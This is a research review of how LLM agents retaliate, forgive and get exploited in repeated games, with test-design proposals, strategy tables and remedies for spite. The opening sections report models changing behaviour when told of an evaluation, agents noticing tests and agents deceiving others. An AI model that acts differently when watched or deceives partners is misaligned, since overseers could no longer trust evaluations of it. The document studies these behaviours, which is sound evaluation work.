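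These rates are minimums, because models that had just been told about the evaluation often didn't mention it. They also don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but at most summaries of the other two models' reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative in the version of the prompt that announced an evaluation. But it also defined success as a high average number of credits, so the models may have been following a new goal. Adding only the sentence about the evaluation would distinguish between the two explanations.

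*Trilemma* (2026) studied groups of five agents acting for different people, with a choice between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. In 70 runs with open-weight models, 128 of the 350 agents voiced some awareness of a test or a simulation. The study compares this awareness with deception for two of the five roles. In those roles, ten agents mentioned a simulation without suspecting a test. They deceived others about as often as their models usually did, but ten agents are too few to rule out an effect.

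### Measuring one property at a time

The foundation proposes testing separate properties of agents, such as exploitability or willingness to sanction others, instead of judging agents by the outcome of one whole scenario. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects interactions between agents. If an agent retaliates in a parts trade, a price negotiation and a disguised matrix game, the retaliation is less likely to be an artifact of one prompt. Some of the tasks could also be harder to recognize as tests.

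The foundation says it doesn't know how sensitive this approach is to how researchers specify the properties. If they define one badly or leave out an important one, their earlier analysis might become obsolete. The worry is justified for exploitability, because in the bargaining tests by Wang, Politi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could have ranked above or below Kimi-K2 on a single exploitability score, depending on whether the score counted the attacker's profit or the target's loss.

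The foundation accepts that simulations can help here too. A tester could measure an agent's forgiveness rate in short tasks, use it to predict whether a partner in a longer simulation would profit by cheating, and then run the simulation to check. If the prediction failed, that would show that the property was badly defined or that other factors mattered more.

### What a test should report

Ye and colleagues offer an audit card on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they tried and limit the claim to what survived. For tests of exploitability and punishment, a report should include at least the following:

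| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Every payoff, and results for at least one rescaled version |
| Horizon | The number of rounds or the chance of another, and what the agent knew about it |
| Opponents | Each opponent's rule or training, with separate results for each |
| Repetitions | The number of independent games, with uncertainty calculated over games instead of rounds |
| Prompt variants | Results for different labels, move orders, layouts and languages, including the worst case |
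| Parsing failures | How often the software couldn't read a reply, and what it recorded instead |
| Understanding | Whether the agent could state the payoffs, recall past moves and work out what a given pair of moves would earn |

Repetitions matter even for large tournaments, such as the seven that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran only once each. Unreadable replies can also make an agent appear to have a disposition it lacks. Ye and colleagues and Han and colleagues both recorded them as defections, although Han and colleagues capped their rate at 2%. Under this rule, an agent that never retaliates would have a measured retaliation rate of 10% if a tenth of its replies were unreadable. Teo's sanction study instead recorded unreadable replies as no punishment.

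An agent that fails the test of understanding should stay in the results, in a separate group. Its moves are weak evidence of how forgiving it is, but a partner could still exploit it.

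## Reducing exploitability without losing deterrence

If tests show that partners can exploit an agent, its developer can make it retaliate more, but the agent may then lose cooperation whenever somebody makes a mistake. The table compares five strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All figures are points per round. The first two columns of figures use a discount factor of 0.9. The last column gives the long-run, undiscounted average when a strategy plays a copy of itself and moves occasionally go wrong.

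| Strategy | Exploitation loss against a constant defector | Deviation gain | Score against a copy, with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.0 | 2 | near 3 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 25% | 0.325 | 0 | near 3 |
| Tit for tat | 0.1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 0.1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1, but no cooperation to protect | near 1 |

Tit for tat and grim trigger lose only the first round to a constant defector, and that round has a weight of 0.1. Generous tit for tat also loses a quarter of a point in each later round, which adds 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to its weighted loss.

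The strategies rank differently in each column. Always defect has the lowest exploitation loss and one of the lowest scores against a copy, while always cooperate is the reverse. The deviation gain doesn't distinguish between the three strategies that retaliate. The right weights for the columns depend on the partners, so a simple average wouldn't help. A company that expects sabotage should give the most weight to the first column, and one whose partners are honest but careless should give the most weight to the last.

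Some strategies are still easy to choose between. Grim trigger never does better than tit for tat in this table, though it can deter defection in shorter relationships. Generous tit for tat matches or nearly matches the always-cooperate strategy in the last column and is much harder to exploit.

### How errors change the best punishment

All three strategies have a zero in the deviation column, but they differ greatly in how firmly they deter defection. A single defection gains 2 points. The defector then loses 2.7 points on average against tit for tat, 18 against grim trigger, and only 2.025 against generous tit for tat.

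If one move in 100 goes wrong, two copies of generous tit for tat still average about 2.96 points a round, but two copies of grim trigger cooperate for only about 50 rounds on average before switching permanently to defection.

An agent can deter defection by a safer margin if it limits how long it punishes. Under one such rule, any defection leads to exactly two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players start afresh. A defector gains 2 points and loses 3.42, so the rule deters more firmly than generous tit for tat. With only one round of mutual defection, the defector would lose 1.8 points, which isn't enough to deter it. Two agents using the two-round rule average about 2.91 points with the same error rate. However, because the agent starts afresh after punishing, a constant defector can cheat it every third round, for an exploitation loss of about 0.37.

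No simple rule does well on every measure, because a player usually can't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) distinguishes partners, which seek mutual cooperation, from rivals, which never end up with less than the other player in the long run. Tit for tat is both if nobody makes mistakes. Once mistakes happen, a player must forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish malicious ones to be a rival. Some strategies manage both, but they generally have to be far more complicated, according to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020).

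Better information may therefore help more than a cleverer rule. In the parts trade, the bearings agent could ask for the warehouse record before deciding whether to retaliate with a short shipment. The check seems worth some delay because both people and LLMs have trouble restoring trust after a betrayal, as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes from earlier research.

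### Whether spite is useful

Two agents may follow the same punishment rule for different reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that training could make agents spiteful, wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. One reason is that spite can work as a commitment.

Suppose a proposer offers to split 10 points with an agent, and both get nothing if the agent refuses. An agent that cares only about points should accept 1. A spiteful agent that values each point the proposer loses at half a point of its own would refuse 3, because the proposer would then lose 7, which is worth 3.5 to the agent. It would accept 4. A proposer that knows this will offer 4, so the spiteful agent earns more points than the first agent, and training that rewards points would favor it. If the proposer doesn't know, it may offer 1, and then both get nothing.

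Spite could also arise even if it doesn't affect other players' offers. If a developer selects whichever agent finishes ahead of the others, harming a competitor is as useful as gaining points. The instruction to beat the other players in Mazur's public goods benchmark created a similar incentive. Agents could also copy spite from people. The Center cites a review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people fit punishments to the offense more than to their deterrent effect, and take revenge even on partners they will never meet again.

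Its suggested remedies include selecting agents by their absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, filtering vengeful examples out of human data, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behavior so that training can penalize it.

The Center acknowledges that this could backfire, because competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they think is less spiteful, but it expects the effect to be small. Competitors may not know what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have already committed to a bargaining position, and in either case their offers wouldn't change. The Center also thinks its remedies matter most for AIs that end up with goals their developers didn't intend, and the objection isn't about worse deals for those AIs.

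The argument from ignorance is only partly convincing. If competitors can't detect spite, it doesn't earn better offers, so training won't favor it as a commitment. The Center itself cites a theoretical result to this effect. If training did produce spite this way, the agent's training partners must have been able to detect it, and removing it could lead similar partners to make worse offers. The argument is stronger for spite that an agent copied from people or learned from competitive scoring.

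There is some evidence that others underreact to an agent's readiness to punish defection, since people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment often defected against GPT-5.2 when they couldn't talk to it.

### Punishments that never happen in training

The Center points out that training may not remove an excessively harsh punishment. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a defection by defecting forever. Neither defects, so neither carries out the threat. An agent that would punish for only one round would earn the same rewards as one that would punish forever, so training doesn't favor the milder agent. The difference appears only after deployment, perhaps when a warehouse miscounts a shipment and the error is mistaken for a defection.

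The Center adds that a model may learn to want to hurt defectors more easily than it learns to work out which punishments deter defection. If so, training could produce a vengeful agent even where one that punished only to deter would have earned the same reward.

An experiment with trading agents fits part of this account. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of agents, each of which had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Selling lowers the price for both agents, and both do better if neither rushes. The researchers identified first trades that would profit one agent if the other didn't react. These trades became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 in training and then became rarer, and apparent retaliation followed the same pattern.

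The agents could still punish defection at the end of training. When the researchers forced one agent to make the profitable first trade, the other sold faster over the next few periods, and in all ten pairs the deviator lost more than it had gained. Punishing left the punisher's payoff about the same. Similar selling plans would have earned the punisher more and hurt the deviator less, so the learned response was harsher than the punisher's own interest required.

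Koulouris and Campajola suggest that deviations became rarer because punishment deterred them. The training schedule may also explain part of the decline, since it steadily reduced random experimentation over the first 30,000 episodes. Either way, the agents had little practice responding to this deviation late in training. That may be why the harsh response persisted, though the experiment doesn't test this.

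Developers could force occasional defections throughout training, some deliberate and some accidental, and score the agent on what follows. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained experimented often, and none ended up playing grim trigger. The agent's training partners need to respond to punishment. If they follow a fixed script, punishing them lowers the agent's score without changing their behavior, and the agent will learn not to punish at all. Advantage Alignment avoids this by rewarding some retaliation that ordinary training would discourage.

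### What happens to strangers if agents can't punish

Making agents less punitive also affects agents that never deal with them. Suppose an exploiter plays a separate long game with each of many partners and can't tell in advance which ones will retaliate. In each game, it defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and watches whether the partner retaliates. If the partner does, the exploiter keeps cooperating; otherwise it defects from then on.

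With a discount factor of 0.9, this scheme earns 4.82 points a round against a partner that always cooperates and 2.93 against tit for tat, while honest cooperation earns 3 against both. The scheme therefore earns more on average than honest cooperation once about 4% of partners never retaliate. Retaliation by the other 96% deters an exploiter that knows whom it is facing, but it can't stop the exploiter from testing everyone.

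Harsher punishment protects the group much better. If the partners that retaliate play grim trigger, an exploiter that tests one of them permanently loses that partner's cooperation. Cheating then benefits the exploiter only if at least about 44% of partners never retaliate. However, harsh punishment also ruins relationships after honest mistakes.

An agent that always cooperates is thus a second-order free rider, and *CoopEval* uses it as an example of one. In that benchmark, all six models tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas, where they couldn't punish anyone afterward. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but much less when the co-players varied.

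Agents may also choose punishments that are too weak. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) simulated a population of agents with assigned strategies. When the language model set the size of the punishments, one strategy dominated the population. In one version of the experiment, other strategies displaced it after the researchers raised the target's loss to six times the punisher's. Because the strategies were assigned, this result is evidence about the size of punishments, not about whether models would choose to punish.

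### When partners disagree about fairness

So far, we have assumed that both players agree on what cooperation means. An agent may also punish a partner that is trying to cooperate but has a different idea of a fair deal.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this with small learning systems, before LLM agents were common. In its simplest game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

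Bach gives the higher total, and Stravinsky gives the more equal result. A fair coin toss between the two maximizes the product of expected payoffs, another standard measure of fairness. All three choices are defensible, but if one player insists on the highest total and the other on equality, both get nothing.

The researchers trained agents to seek the best outcome under one welfare function (a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the two players together) and to punish partners that depart from it. They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In games with several fair outcomes, they did somewhat worse even if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. In a more complex game about collecting coins, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow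 a different welfare function for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner's behavior fits another function in the set, an agent of this kind picks from the set again, at random in the main version. It punishes only if no function in the set explains the behavior. Cooperation improved significantly when at least one of the two agents was flexible in this way, and in the Bach or Stravinsky game it failed only when their sets had no function in common.

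However, a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible one. If the first player accepts either principle and the second accepts only equality, they always end up with Stravinsky. The first player gets 2 points instead of 4, and the second gets 2 instead of 1. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental, because any agent that tries to guess and accommodate its partner's principle can be exploited by one that doesn't.

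The damage is limited, however, because the first player still earns more than its security value, the 4/3 points a round it could guarantee itself by choosing Bach a third of the time. Its flexibility therefore counts toward the partner's gain, not as an exploitation loss. A developer can also restrict which principles the agent accepts. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial welfare function favors the second pair, so an agent could accommodate every reasonable idea of fairness and still refuse a demand for it.

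The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs exactly. Real partners could misstate theirs, which would make it easier to present a greedy demand as a principled one.

### Telling deterrence from spite

The Center wants agents that sometimes punish, so a useful test has to show why an agent punishes. The four tests in the table are proposals, except where the last column shows that researchers have run a version.

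| Change to the game | Agent that punishes to deter | Vengeful agent | Run with LLM agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the future | Stops punishing | Continues | Yes, in one-round games |
| Hide the punishment from its target and from bystanders | Stops punishing | Continues | Proposal |
| Raise the price of punishing | Stops when the price exceeds the future benefit | Has a limit that doesn't depend on the future | Only in one-round games |
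| Reveal that the defection was an error | Stops punishing | Also stops | Proposal; tests of apologies come closest |

The easiest test is to **remove future rounds**. In Liu and colleagues' one-round game, the models punished more often than people did. All except GPT-3.5 also reported more positive emotions after punishing than after letting an unfair split stand. In a person, such reports would hint at a taste for punishment, but a model can learn to write them from human text.

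Punishing in a last round doesn't prove spite, because the agent may not have worked out what a last round means. The Qwen models that Teo tested cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in a round clearly marked as the last. They seem to have reacted to the type of game without working out what followed from their position in it. Before interpreting an agent's punishments, a tester should therefore check whether it behaves any differently in the last round.

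An agent might also punish in the last round because it follows a policy it would have chosen in advance. Such a policy deters only if the agent carries it out even when punishing no longer benefits it. The Center thinks such policies might be desirable in principle, though difficult to train.

Hiding the punishment from its target deals with that objection, because a policy designed to deter has no reason to include punishments that nobody will discover. The tester could add random variation to every player's score and tell the agent that a deduction will therefore look like bad luck. The lost points shouldn't limit what the target can do later, or the agent might punish simply to weaken it.

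Raising the price of punishment is most informative if the tester also varies the length of the game. In the four-player public goods game, each contributor earns 8 more tokens for each round that a former free rider contributes fully. If one punishment makes the free rider contribute fully from then on, an agent interested only in its own tokens should pay up to 8 tokens to punish when one round remains and up to 24 when three remain. At a price of 12, it should punish only in the longer game, whereas a vengeful agent would make the same choice in both.

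Existing studies varied only the cost of punishing. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate regardless of cost, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished and reacted little to either cost or unfairness. There was no later round, so neither model could have benefited from deterring the target. These results measure how much a model will pay to enforce fairness or take revenge.

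Telling an agent that its partner defected by accident can't show whether it punishes to deter or to take revenge, because an accident gives a vengeful agent nothing to avenge. The message can still identify agents that retaliate automatically or enjoy harming anyone. The game's software should deliver it, because the partner might lie.

An apology is weaker evidence than such a notice, but it gives some idea of how models respond. When Ufeoshi and colleagues told GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that both players had just defected, nearly all of them apologized and then cooperated. When only one had defected and apologized, its victim cooperated much less often. General distrust of defectors can't easily explain this difference, because the agents in the first case also faced a partner that had just defected. The victims may have wanted to even the score, or to protect themselves from a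 partner that had defected against a cooperator. Verifying that the defection was an error would help distinguish these motives, because it would remove most of the reason for self-protection.

### Substitutes for retaliation

An agent needs to punish less if something else makes cheating unprofitable. *CoopEval* compares four arrangements: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. It proves that each can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediators were most effective at getting capable models to cooperate.

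**Binding contracts** change the payoffs directly. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5 points. A lone defector then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and its victim gets 2.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better move whatever the other player does, and neither has to retaliate. Both sides must agree to the contract beforehand, and there must be a way to verify what each side did and collect the payment. Sellers could also use the same kind of contract to enforce a price cartel.

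A written promise is much weaker without enforcement. In the supply contracts that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues studied, telling agents not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents' profits also fell, so their owners would have a reason to leave the instruction out.

Enforcement can also hold an agent to a bad contract. In tests by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts weren't expected to benefit both sides. Unless their prompts encouraged it, the agents also left out clauses covering failed deliveries. An agent that negotiates this poorly may be safer if it can still back out of its contracts.

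**A mediator** makes moves for the players that delegate to it. It can announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one delegates. No player can then gain by refusing to delegate, and a player that delegates is never cheated. The players must trust the mediator and know its whole plan in advance.

**Leaving** limits an agent's losses without harming anyone, but the agent needs somewhere else to go. Whether it deters cheating depends on how quickly the cheat finds another victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points in total. A cheat that finds a new, trusting partner every round gets 50. If it has to spend one round without a partner or any income after each defection, it gets only 26.3. Even a short delay can be enough, but agents that can open a new account in seconds may face no delay.

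Reputation can create that delay by warning future partners. This works only if identities last, records are honest and the cheat is likely to need new partners. The records should also show what provoked each defection. Otherwise an agent that punished a cheat looks like the cheat, and agents that care about their records will stop punishing. *CoopEval* notes that more detailed histories can help in theory, although people seem to rely on simpler ones.

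**Outside enforcement** requires someone with access to evidence and the power to impose a penalty, which the whistleblowers in the DeepMind study lacked. The penalty must also be large enough to make up for cheating that goes unnoticed. If defecting gains 2 points and the enforcer catches one defection in four, the fine has to exceed 8 points. Agents can then leave punishment to the enforcer, but they still need to notice cheating and report it accurately.

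**Safe Pareto improvements** are changes to how agents bargain that should leave no party worse off. Threats will still sometimes fail, but the changes are meant to make those failures less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can tell his agent to act as if Alice burning the $100 would be just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

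The researchers tested four ways of giving an LLM agent a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios. Prompting alone worked much less well than fine-tuning the model or splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the three-prompt method, the first prompt detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a decision without mentioning the surrogate goal. This keeps the model from refusing just because it knows the threat is harmless. The method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

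A surrogate goal reduces the damage when Bob's agent refuses to give in, but it doesn't make the agent less exploitable, since the agent gives in as often as before. It also works only if Alice believes that the agent really minds when she burns her money. She has reason to doubt this, because Bob loses nothing when she does so and could quietly remove the goal.
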